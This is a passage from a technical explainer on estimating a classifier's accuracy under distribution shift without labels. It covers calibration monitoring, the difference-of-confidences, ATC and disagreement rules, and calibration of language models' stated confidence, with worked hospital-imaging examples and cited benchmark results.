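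*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) stresses that the labelled cases must be a random sample from the target. Hospitals rarely choose biopsies at random. Suppose the classifier is overconfident by 20 points on suspicious-looking lesions and by 5 points on the others, and each kind makes up half of the photographs. Average confidence then exceeds accuracy by 12.5 points. If doctors biopsy only the suspicious lesions, the correction subtracts 20 points, and the accuracy estimate is 7.5 points too low. If the hospital sets the probability of labelling each case, it can correct for the selection by dividing each labelled case's weight by that probability, but not for lesions that had no chance of a biopsy.

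### How many labels it takes to find a gap

The hospital may only want to know whether average confidence is badly wrong. It can then test whether the average of $C - Z$ on its labelled cases differs from zero. For a gap of size $g$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding the gap needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{Var}(Z - C)}{g^2}$$

labelled cases. With the variance of 0.139, a gap of 0.12, like that caused by the blurred photographs, takes about 76 labels. A gap of 0.03 takes about 1,210, because a gap a quarter as large needs 16 times as many. Overconfidence usually raises the variance somewhat, so these figures are slightly low. A hospital that can afford 100 biopsies can therefore detect a serious failure but can't confirm that the estimate is accurate to within 3 points.

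### Monitoring calibration as labels arrive

Labels often arrive one at a time, for example when a biopsy result comes back weeks after the photograph. The hospital could test for a gap after every result, but repeated tests at a fixed 5% level would eventually raise a false alarm. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control. It uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so the hospital doesn't need to look inside the model. Their version is for two-class problems, but we can apply it here by treating "the prediction is correct" as the event and $C$ as its stated probability.

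The user first chooses a change worth detecting, such as a halving of the odds of a correct prediction. At a confidence of 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.667. Each result then adds the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before:

- a correct prediction adds log(0.667 / 0.8) = −0.18
- a wrong prediction adds log(0.333 / 0.2) = +0.51

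The chart keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. If 80% of predictions are correct, the total falls by 0.04 per case on average, so it stays near zero. If only 66.7% are correct, it rises by 0.05 per case on average. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a limit. Franck and colleagues set this limit by simulating thousands of outcome sequences from a calibrated model with the same stated probabilities.

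In their simulations with one outcome at a time, a false alarm came after about 230 cases on average. When the odds had halved, the chart signalled after about 38 cases. A stricter limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

They also trained an image classifier to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, leaving birds and aeroplanes out of both training and recalibration. They set the chart's false-alarm rate at one in 100,000 per image, and it gave no alarm over 3,500 familiar images. When birds and aeroplanes then began to make up half of the images, it signalled after 33 images. The conditions were favourable because the new kinds appeared suddenly and in large numbers. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that detection would probably have taken longer if they had appeared only occasionally.

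Whether a chart detects a loss of calibration also depends on which change it is set up to detect. Of four charts run on these images, two detected the loss and two missed it because they were set up to detect changes in the opposite direction. A hospital that doesn't know which change to expect should therefore run several charts, although this produces more false alarms.

Franck and colleagues advise against responding to an alarm only by recalibrating on recent labels, because the cause may be a new version of the model, a change in conditions or a kind of object that the model has never seen. The alarm is also delayed by the time it takes to get labels. If biopsy results take six weeks, a camera replaced today will affect six weeks of estimates before the first relevant label is added to the chart.

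## Estimating accuracy when the kind of shift is unknown

The second hospital may be unable to tell what kind of shift it faces or get any labels. It can still do more than average the model's confidences, because the first hospital's labelled photographs show how confidence relates to accuracy there. Several rules apply part of that relation to the new photographs, and each depends on something staying the same between the hospitals.

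### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed the simplest of these rules:

1. On labelled source data, compute the accuracy and the average confidence.
2. On the unlabelled target data, compute the average confidence.
3. Subtract the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy.

$$\text{estimated accuracy}_T = \text{accuracy}_S - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T)$$

If source accuracy is 0.80 and average confidence falls from 0.86 on the source to 0.78 on the target, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. Plain averaging would give 0.78. The 6-point difference is the classifier's overconfidence on the source, so the estimate is exact if the classifier is equally overconfident on the target. If its overconfidence has grown to 15 points, the true accuracy is 0.63 and the estimate is 9 points too high.

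When average confidence already equals accuracy on the source, the rule gives the same number as plain averaging, so it adds little after source calibration. On ImageNet's natural shifts, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 8.1 points for the rule without temperature scaling, less than half that of plain averaging. After scaling, the errors were 5.8 points for the rule and 6.0 for plain averaging.

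Calibrating before applying the rule is still better. Suppose a two-class network has 0.881 accuracy on source photographs, and its two logits differ by 4 on every one, giving a confidence of 0.982. On the target the logits differ by only 2, so confidence falls by 0.101 to 0.881, and the rule gives an accuracy of 0.881 − 0.101 = 0.780. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 would have made source confidence equal to accuracy. Target confidence would then be 0.731, and so would the rule's estimate. Without scaling, confidence falls less because it starts closer to 1, where it changes little as the logits shrink. In Garg and colleagues' main results, scaling first reduced the rule's error on every dataset except one, a set of cell images, where it made no difference.

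Anyone who implements these rules from Garg and colleagues' paper should correct two formulas. The paper defines average confidence as an estimate of the error rate, but it estimates accuracy, and the error rate is one minus it. The formula for the difference of confidences has the wrong sign. In the example it would give an error of 0.20 + 0.78 − 0.86 = 0.12, so a fall in confidence would make the classifier look better. The correct version is

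$$\text{estimated error}_T = \text{error}_S + \text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T = 0.20 + 0.86 - 0.78 = 0.28$$

The slips are probably only in the text, because the reported errors of the two rules are close after scaling, as they should be if the right formulas were used.

### Fitting the difference to labelled shifts

Accuracy may fall faster than confidence. If the hospital has several labelled datasets that differ from the source, it can plot the fall in accuracy on each against the fall in confidence and fit a line. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points for each point of confidence, an 8-point fall in confidence implies a 12-point fall in accuracy, which lowers the estimate in the example to 0.68. This method allows for growing overconfidence but assumes that it grows at the same rate as in the labelled datasets.

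Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on artificially damaged photographs and tested it on natural shifts. The mean absolute error was 5.0 points, compared with 7.2 for the unfitted rule and 9.2 for plain averaging. But on the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, the error was 38.9 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead reduced that error to 29.3.

The fit can also increase the error, as it did on two of eight kinds of artificial damage, both blurs, and for one of the 12 networks on natural shifts. That network's training data included artificially altered images, so the line fitted to the damaged photographs was probably misleading.

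Guillory and colleagues also fitted lines to other measures of how far the data had shifted. One was the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features on two datasets. On kinds of artificial damage left out of the fit, the Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences both had an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, the Fréchet distance did worse than simply averaging the confidences. A rule that works on artificial damage may therefore fail on a natural shift, such as a new camera.

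New subpopulations are a harder test. Garg and colleagues fitted the line on familiar subpopulations in the four BREEDS collections and applied it to new ones. The fit reduced the error from 22–30 points to 9–18 points.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own rule, average thresholded confidence or ATC, counts cases instead of averaging them:

1. Give every labelled source case a score, such as its confidence.
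2. Choose the threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy.
3. Report the share of target cases above the same threshold as the target accuracy.

Here are ten source cases and ten target cases, each sorted by confidence.

| Source confidence | Source prediction | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.91 |
| 0.93 | right | 0.86 |
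| 0.90 | wrong | 0.79 |
| 0.88 | right | 0.74 |
| 0.82 | right | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | right | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.52 |

Seven of the ten source predictions are right, so the threshold is set at 0.72, which leaves seven source cases above it. Five of the ten target cases are above 0.72, so the estimated target accuracy is 50%. From the same numbers, plain averaging gives 74% and the difference of confidences gives 63%.

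With so few source cases, any threshold between 0.70 and 0.75 leaves seven of them above it, but the estimate ranges from 40% to 60% depending on which threshold we pick. More source cases narrow this range.

The threshold doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. On the source, the prediction at 0.90 is wrong but above it, and the one at 0.60 is right but below it. The count comes out correct because there is one of each. In general,

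$$\text{ATC} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{wrong and above}) - P(\text{right and below})$$

because the right predictions above the threshold count towards both terms on the left and cancel. Step 2 makes the two probabilities equal on the source. The rule is exact on the target if they are equal there too.

This condition differs from the one that plain averaging needs, and neither implies the other. The calibrated classifier from earlier has confidence 0.9 on 80% of source cases and 0.6 on the other 20%, so its accuracy is 0.84. ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 84% of source cases fall above it. If a tiny random amount is added to each confidence to break ties, those cases are the whole 0.9 group and a fifth of the 0.6 group. On a target with 20% of cases at 0.9 and 80% at 0.6, ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36. The true accuracy is 0.66, which plain averaging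 gives exactly.

Step 1 can use a score other than the confidence. Garg and colleagues also used negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which takes all the class probabilities into account and is highest when one class has all the probability. With two classes, both scores put the cases in the same order and temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so ATC gives the same estimate with either score, with or without scaling. With more classes, scaling can change the order and usually improves the estimate.

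After source calibration, the entropy version's error was 0.80 points on ImageNet's natural shifts. On ENTITY-30 with new subpopulations it was 10.57 points.

### A model in which the threshold is exact

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is exact, given enough source data, in a simple two-class model. Each input has a reliable feature, which always indicates the true class, and a hint, which sometimes indicates the wrong one. In skin photographs, the hint might be a ruler that doctors mostly place beside melanomas. The shift changes only how often the hint is wrong.

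For example, suppose the reliable evidence for the true class is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. A correct hint adds 1 to it and a wrong hint subtracts 1. The classifier is right when the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value.

- With a correct hint, the total is at least 1.5, so the prediction is always right and very confident.
- With a wrong hint, the total lies between −0.5 and 1.5. A quarter of these predictions are wrong, those with a total below zero.

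On the source, the hint is wrong in 10% of cases, so the error rate is 2.5%. The threshold must fall just above the 2.5% of cases with the lowest confidence. These are the quarter of wrong-hint cases whose total is between −0.25 and 0.25.

If the hint is instead wrong for 80% of target cases, the error rate rises to 20%, a quarter of 80%. The share of cases below the threshold also rises to 20%, for the same reason, so the estimate is exact. Plain averaging, the difference of confidences and the disagreement rule described below all failed in Garg and colleagues' simulation of the model.

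The guarantee depends on the reliable evidence keeping its distribution. Suppose this evidence shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.0 on the target, perhaps because of blurring. Every case with a wrong hint now has a negative total, so accuracy is 20%. But only half of these cases, those with a total above −0.25, fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates 60%, which is 40 points too high.

Garg and colleagues give this kind of shrinkage as their example of bias, but it makes the estimate wrong only if it removes cases near the threshold. If the evidence had shrunk to between 0.5 and 1.5, half of the cases with a wrong hint would be misclassified and half would be below the threshold. The estimate would still be exact, at 60%.

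### Disagreement between two trained copies

A third approach ignores the confidences. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, studied networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in which chance affects the result. The rule has three steps:

1. Train two copies of the network on the same data, with different random starting values or a different order of examples.
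2. Run both on the unlabelled target data.
3. Report the share of cases on which their predictions differ as the error rate.

If the two copies differ on 20 of 100 photographs, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This estimate can be wrong because the copies can agree on a wrong answer. With two classes, their average error rate is half the share of photographs on which they disagree plus the share on which both are wrong. The estimate is right only if both are wrong on 10 of the 100. If both have learnt that a ruler means melanoma and both misclassify 30, their average error rate is 40%, twice the estimated 20%.

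Jiang and colleagues found a condition under which the equality holds on average over all pairs of copies. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of all possible copies that predict class $k$ for input $x$. These shares form the ensemble's probabilities. The condition is that these probabilities are classwise calibrated. Two random copies agree with probability

$$E\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)^2\Big]$$

and a random copy is right with probability

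$$E\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y = k\}\Big]$$

Classwise calibration lets us replace $\mathbf{1}\{Y = k\}$ with $q_k(X)$ when we average over inputs with the same $q_k$. The two expressions are then equal, so agreement equals accuracy and disagreement equals error.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticize this result for following trivially from the definition of calibration. They show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the shares need to match the true frequencies only after pooling all classes. They also point out that an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is not enough, because the ECE covers only the predicted class.

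An earlier example shows why. If the copies' votes always split 60%, 30% and 10% while the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the leading class is perfectly calibrated. Two copies agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, but a random copy is right with probability 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.42.

The criticism matters in practice because the disagreement rule requires a form of calibration on the target, which source labels can't verify. Plain averaging has the same problem with a different form of calibration, but it needs only half the training compute.

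### The errors side by side

Garg and colleagues ran all three rules on the same data. The table gives each rule's mean absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling, which does not affect disagreement.

| Data and shift | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC, confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
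| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.07 | 4.77 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| Satellite images, natural | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews, natural | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Online comments, natural | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Handwritten digits, natural | 14.56 | 24.42 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| LIVING-17, new subpopulations | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
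| ENTITY-30, new subpopulations | 25.42 | 23.16 | 14.30 | 10.57 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but neither of its two scores was always better. On ImageNet's synthetic shifts, temperature scaling raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points. For new subpopulations, ATC's error was roughly half that of the other rules, but still too large for most decisions about whether to use a classifier.

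Disagreement did worst on the reviews, the comments and the digits. On the reviews, this may be partly because a text doesn't show whether its author gave four stars or five. Two copies can agree on the likelier rating and both be wrong.

### Separate corrections for each class

All the rules so far apply the same correction to every prediction. Li and colleagues argue that a single correction fails when some classes are much rarer than others, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each predicted class.

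For example, the classifier might be 10 points overconfident when it predicts "mole" and 10 points underconfident when it predicts "melanoma". At the first hospital, 90% of predictions are "mole", so the classifier is overconfident by 9 − 1 = 8 points overall, and the ordinary difference of confidences subtracts 8 points. If only half the predictions at the second hospital are "mole", the two errors cancel there, so subtracting 8 points makes the estimate 8 points too low. Subtracting 10 points from "mole" confidences and adding 10 to "melanoma" confidences gives the right answer at both hospitals.

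This works if the overconfidence within each predicted class stays the same, but a label shift usually changes it. In the irregular-border example, the classifier was already calibrated for each predicted class at the first hospital, so a class-specific difference would change nothing and the estimate would still be 6 points too high. Li and colleagues describe their method as comparatively robust to changed class frequencies. In their severe test, with target data from only the two rarest of ten classes, class-specific corrections reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

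MOVAL can also average the results of several rules into an ensemble. It was tested in 6,572 settings, but these cover six tasks, half of which involve outlining organs or lesions in scans. The accuracy results for classifiers come from 197 shifted test sets, of which 190 are artificially damaged versions of CIFAR images and seven are collections of skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with confidence as the score for each rule used alone.

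| Test data | Plain average | Temperature scaling | Difference of confidences | ATC | ATC, scaled and class-specific | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 32.6 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 46.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, other institutions | 20.8 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The ensemble's error is 81% to 95% smaller than that of plain averaging. Temperature scaling before averaging achieves most of this reduction, removing 80% and 87% of the plain error on the two CIFAR sets and 47% on the skin lesions. The ensemble's error is still 57% to 65% smaller than that of this calibrated average.

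Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and chose a different combination of rules for each task and metric. A hospital that has to choose the combination in advance should expect somewhat larger errors. The ensemble beat class-specific ATC only on the skin lesions, by 0.8 points. Its errors across those seven collections had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The results do support ATC over the difference of confidences, and Li and colleagues had proposed neither rule.

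Class-specific corrections also need labelled cases from every class. Li and colleagues recommend tens of labelled source cases per class, and about 60 for the most stable results. They suggest that rare classes share a correction.

### Using the spread of predictions across classes

After a shift, a classifier sometimes assigns most inputs to a few classes with high confidence, so average confidence stays high although many predictions are wrong. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares 12 scores, some of which also reflect how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

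The best was the nuclear norm. Write the probability vectors of $n$ target cases as the rows of a matrix $P$ with one column for each of the $K$ classes. The score is

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, K)\, n}}$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction, so the sum is large when the rows are confident and point to different classes. With four photographs and two classes, the score behaves like this:

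| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain "mole", two certain "melanoma" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four certain "mole" | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Four undecided, 0.5 for each class | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To turn the score into an accuracy, we again need labelled shifted datasets and a fitted line. Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line through their test sets explained the classifier's accuracy from each score. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, averaged 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC, 0.865 for the difference of confidences and 0.863 for average confidence.

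These figures don't measure the size of the errors without a fit. For any one classifier, the difference of confidences is average confidence plus a constant, so the two have almost the same $R^2$. In Li and colleagues' tests, that constant changed the error by 5 to 38 points.

The spread of predictions is informative only if we know how common the classes are. A perfect classifier gets a nuclear norm score of 0.80 on 98 moles and 2 melanomas, lower than its score on 50 of each. In Deng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, scores that combine confidence and spread became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and the difference of confidences still tracked accuracy.

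Another of the 12 scores, confidence optimal transport, makes the dependence explicit. It assigns each case to a class so that the classes have prescribed shares, then finds the largest gap between the case's probabilities and certainty about the assigned class. The average gap is the estimated error rate. If four photographs all have probabilities of 0.9 for "mole" and 0.1 for "melanoma", but half should be melanomas, the two assigned to "mole" have gaps of 0.1 and the two assigned to "melanoma" have gaps of 0.9, so the estimated error rate is 0.5. Averaging the confidences would give an estimated error rate of 0.1.

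*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) evaluates a transport estimate that takes its prescribed class shares from the training labels. Most of the estimate's errors were below 10 percentage points, and they were less sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than the errors of average confidence were. However, if the true class shares have changed since training, the prescribed shares are wrong.

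### Choosing a rule and finding out if it is wrong

The best way to choose a rule is to test each one on shifted data with known diagnoses. The first hospital may have diagnosed photographs from an older camera or another clinic. It can hide the diagnoses, apply each rule and compare the estimates with the true accuracy. The test is informative only if its shift resembles the one the hospital will face. For a rule with a fitted line, the hospital should also leave at least one kind of shift out of the fit, because success on familiar kinds of damage did not carry over to natural shifts in Guillory and colleagues' tests.

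Without such data, ATC after source calibration has the best record on ordinary changes in images, and class-specific thresholds are worth trying if the classes are very unequal. But if doctors have removed cases according to the classifier's confidence, calibrated averaging is exact and ATC can be far off. If the hospital knows that its class shares have not changed, it has good reason to use a transport estimate, which uses that fact.

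Computing several estimates takes very little work. In the ten-case example, they were 74%, 63% and 50%, so at most one of the three conditions can hold. Li and colleagues likewise treat a wide spread between confidence scores as a sign of a severe shift.

Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence, because most of these rules use the same classifier's outputs. A concept shift, for example, leaves all the estimates unchanged. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing rules for relying only on the model under test, and adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence. That helps with mistakes the two models don't share, but not with a concept shift.

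A random sample of labelled target cases can test each rule's condition directly.

| Rule | What the labelled target cases should show |
|---|---|
| Average confidence after source calibration | Average confidence equal to accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | The same overconfidence as on the source |
| ATC | As many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it |
| Class-specific rules | The rule's condition met within each predicted class |
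| Disagreement | Copies that differ as often as one of them is wrong |
| Transport | Classes in the prescribed shares |

When the rules give very different estimates, it takes few labels to tell them apart. About 30 are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 74% from one of 50%, with the same error rates as in the earlier test for a gap. With so few labels, the rule that comes closest may do so by chance, so the hospital shouldn't simply adopt it. It can instead use the labels in the corrected average from the previous section, which is unbiased even if every rule in the table has failed.

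## Average confidence and accuracy in language models

The proof that average confidence equals accuracy doesn't use the argmax, so it can also apply to a language model, which may answer in free text, give different answers to the same question, and have several numbers that could serve as its confidence. Let $Z$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be any number attached to the answer. If $P(Z = 1 \mid c) = c$ for every value of $c$ that occurs, the same proof shows that accuracy, $E[Z]$, equals average confidence, $E[c]$.

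To define calibration, we only need a rule for marking answers right or wrong and a confidence number paired with each answer. The model can choose its answer in any way, and a different model can produce the number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration in this general way for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Three sources for the number

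On a multiple-choice question, we can measure a language model's confidence by the probability it gives to the option it chooses. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so we take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. This is the closest equivalent of a classifier's softmax confidence, but it only measures confidence at the moment the model writes the letter. If the model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. In the three models for which they had both option probabilities and stated confidence percentages, the option probabilities tended to be higher.

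Agreement among sampled answers can also measure confidence for free text. If we ask a model the same question ten times and seven answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This requires ten answers instead of one, and small samples exaggerate agreement. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Two samples agree half the time, giving a confidence of 1, and otherwise differ, giving 0.5, so the average confidence is 0.75. With ten samples, the average is still 0.62, although the true probability of each answer is 0.5.

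Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires only a prompt, so this method also works with commercial models that hide their probabilities. The percentage is generated text and tends to be a round number. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

Nothing about any of these numbers guarantees that it matches how often the answers are right.

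### Top answers and sampled answers

Language models usually sample their answers from their own probabilities, and this affects accuracy. Suppose a model gives options A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on each of many questions. Suppose also that these probabilities are right, so A is correct for 70% of the questions, B for 20% and C for 10%.

| Correct option | Share of questions | Is the top answer (A) correct? | Chance that a sampled answer is correct |
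|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes | 0.7 |
| B | 20% | no | 0.2 |
| C | 10% | no | 0.1 |
| All | 100% | 70% of the time | 0.54 |

A model that always gives the top answer is right 70% of the time. A model that samples its answer is right with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

Someone who samples the answers but averages the highest probabilities would therefore overestimate accuracy by 16 percentage points, even though the probabilities are perfect. The correct average uses the probability of the answer the model gave. That probability is 0.7 for 70% of the answers, 0.2 for 20% and 0.1 for 10%, so the average is 0.54.

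A sampled answer can be any of the options, so errors in the lower probabilities matter as well as errors in the highest, as they did for disagreement between two trained copies.

The fraction of samples that agree is a measure of confidence in the majority answer. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, 0.7 is a confidence for their shared answer. Using it for a single sampled answer repeats the 16-point mistake.

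### Confidence in a response and in the model's capability

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using a confidence to estimate whether a particular response is correct and using it to estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly if we sample a new response. They call this likelihood the model's capability on the question, and the last column of the table above lists it.

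Let $\mu$ be the capability on a question and $s$ a confidence given before the model answers. The expected squared error of $s$ for one sampled response is

$$E\big[(s - Z)^2\big] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The second term comes from the random choice of response and, like the irreducible loss earlier, remains even if $s$ is a perfect estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the first term alone.

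For overall accuracy, the two kinds of confidence have the same target, because the average capability over a set of questions is the expected share of correct responses. We could estimate that share before the model answers any questions, which saves the compute needed to generate answers. Yang and colleagues define perfect calibration as $s = \mu$ on every question, but the equality between average confidence and accuracy only requires that the average capability among questions with confidence $s$ be $s$.

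Two models can have the same accuracy, and average confidence equal to it, but solve different numbers of questions when given several attempts. Suppose both have 50% accuracy. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question on every attempt solves 94% of them at least once in four attempts. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest still solves only half after four attempts.

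A Brier score measured against capability also can't be compared with one measured against single responses. Yang and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets, sampling 100 responses per question to estimate capability. On GPQA, a set of hard exam questions, a small separate model that takes Olmo-3-7B's internal activations as input had a Brier score of 0.107 against capability. Based on their other figures, the average of $\mu(1 - \mu)$ was about 0.121, so the same confidences would score about 0.228 against single responses.

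The study doesn't report average confidence, but its score limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. The score is an average squared gap, which is never smaller than the square of the average gap. When Qwen3-8B stated its chance of correctly answering factual questions from SimpleQA, its score was 0.467, so its average confidence could have differed from its accuracy by up to 68 percentage points. After a correction fitted to labelled training questions, the score fell to 0.027 and the limit to 16 points.

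### Harder questions widen the gap

Michael and colleagues report average confidence beside accuracy. Their study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions, and they preregistered it, committing to an analysis plan in advance. For multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned briefly and then stated a probability for every option. The table averages the published results over the 11 models.

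| Questions | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test (LSAT) | 84.0 | 58.6 |
| Supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| Reading questions from a college entrance test (SAT) | 82.0 | 94.4 |

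Average confidence was about 25 points too high on the logic puzzles and 12 points too low on the reading questions. Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall. Weighting the rows above by number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, so they must have scored or weighted some sets differently. The gap is 9 points in both cases.

Individual models differed more than these averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 84% confidence and 98% accuracy on the reading questions, but 81% confidence and 42% accuracy on the logic puzzles. If we had labels for the reading questions only, the difference of confidences would predict 94% accuracy on the puzzles, which is 53 points too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, had 98% confidence and 97% accuracy on the puzzles. Michael and colleagues dropped every puzzle that any model had failed to answer in the required format, which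 left only 86 of the 230, so each puzzle accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points.

The sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true probability, so the accuracy figures contain no sampling noise.

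For the 1-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than accuracy did. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

A change in difficulty alone is therefore a distribution shift that can break the equality. Suppose 32% of a test's questions are 1-year questions and 68% are 20-year questions. With the averages above, confidence and accuracy on the test are both about 66%.

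| Share of 1-year questions | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 57.4 | 50.8 |
| 100% | 34.2 | 9.6 |

This is a covariate shift because only the frequency of each kind of question has changed. Someone who checked the model on the first mix and then used it on the third would overestimate its accuracy by 25 points.

A model that was calibrated on the original mix can still show the hard–easy effect. The calibrated classifier in the example with sharp and blurred photographs showed it because its confidence didn't reflect the blur.

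Reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their accuracy 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for chat models. When difficulty rose by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points for reasoning models and 7.3 for chat models. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because at least half of the responses from GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained specific values that pointed to the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of this, and its average confidence was still only 1.4 points below its accuracy.

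### Working out the gap from an ECE

Most other studies report a Brier score or an ECE, and neither gives the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and whose confidence is always 90% has a Brier score of 0.09 and no gap. A model that is right 91% of the time and whose confidence is always 100% has the same Brier score but a gap of 9 points.

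ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The ECE limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy, which gives the ranges in the last column.

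| Model | Brier score | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 69–83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7 | 8.6 | 74–91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5 | 14.1 | 60–89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8 | 16.9 | 41–75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3 | 34.4 | 21–90 |

A chart in the paper shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which narrows the first range to an average confidence between 69% and 76%. So not all recent models are overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions and exact words, so its average confidence was probably near the top of its range.

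The scoring of refusals also affects the gap. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence. A random choice is right 25% of the time, so refusals count as perfectly calibrated and pull the average gap towards zero. GPT-5 Nano refused 19% of the time, often because a question asked for text from a copyrighted book.

Michael and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, but we can't use these models to compare the two studies' questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for confidence as one whole number and told the models that 25 meant guessing, while Michael and colleagues asked for brief reasoning and a probability for every option. A difference in the gap between average confidence and accuracy could therefore come from the questions or the prompts.

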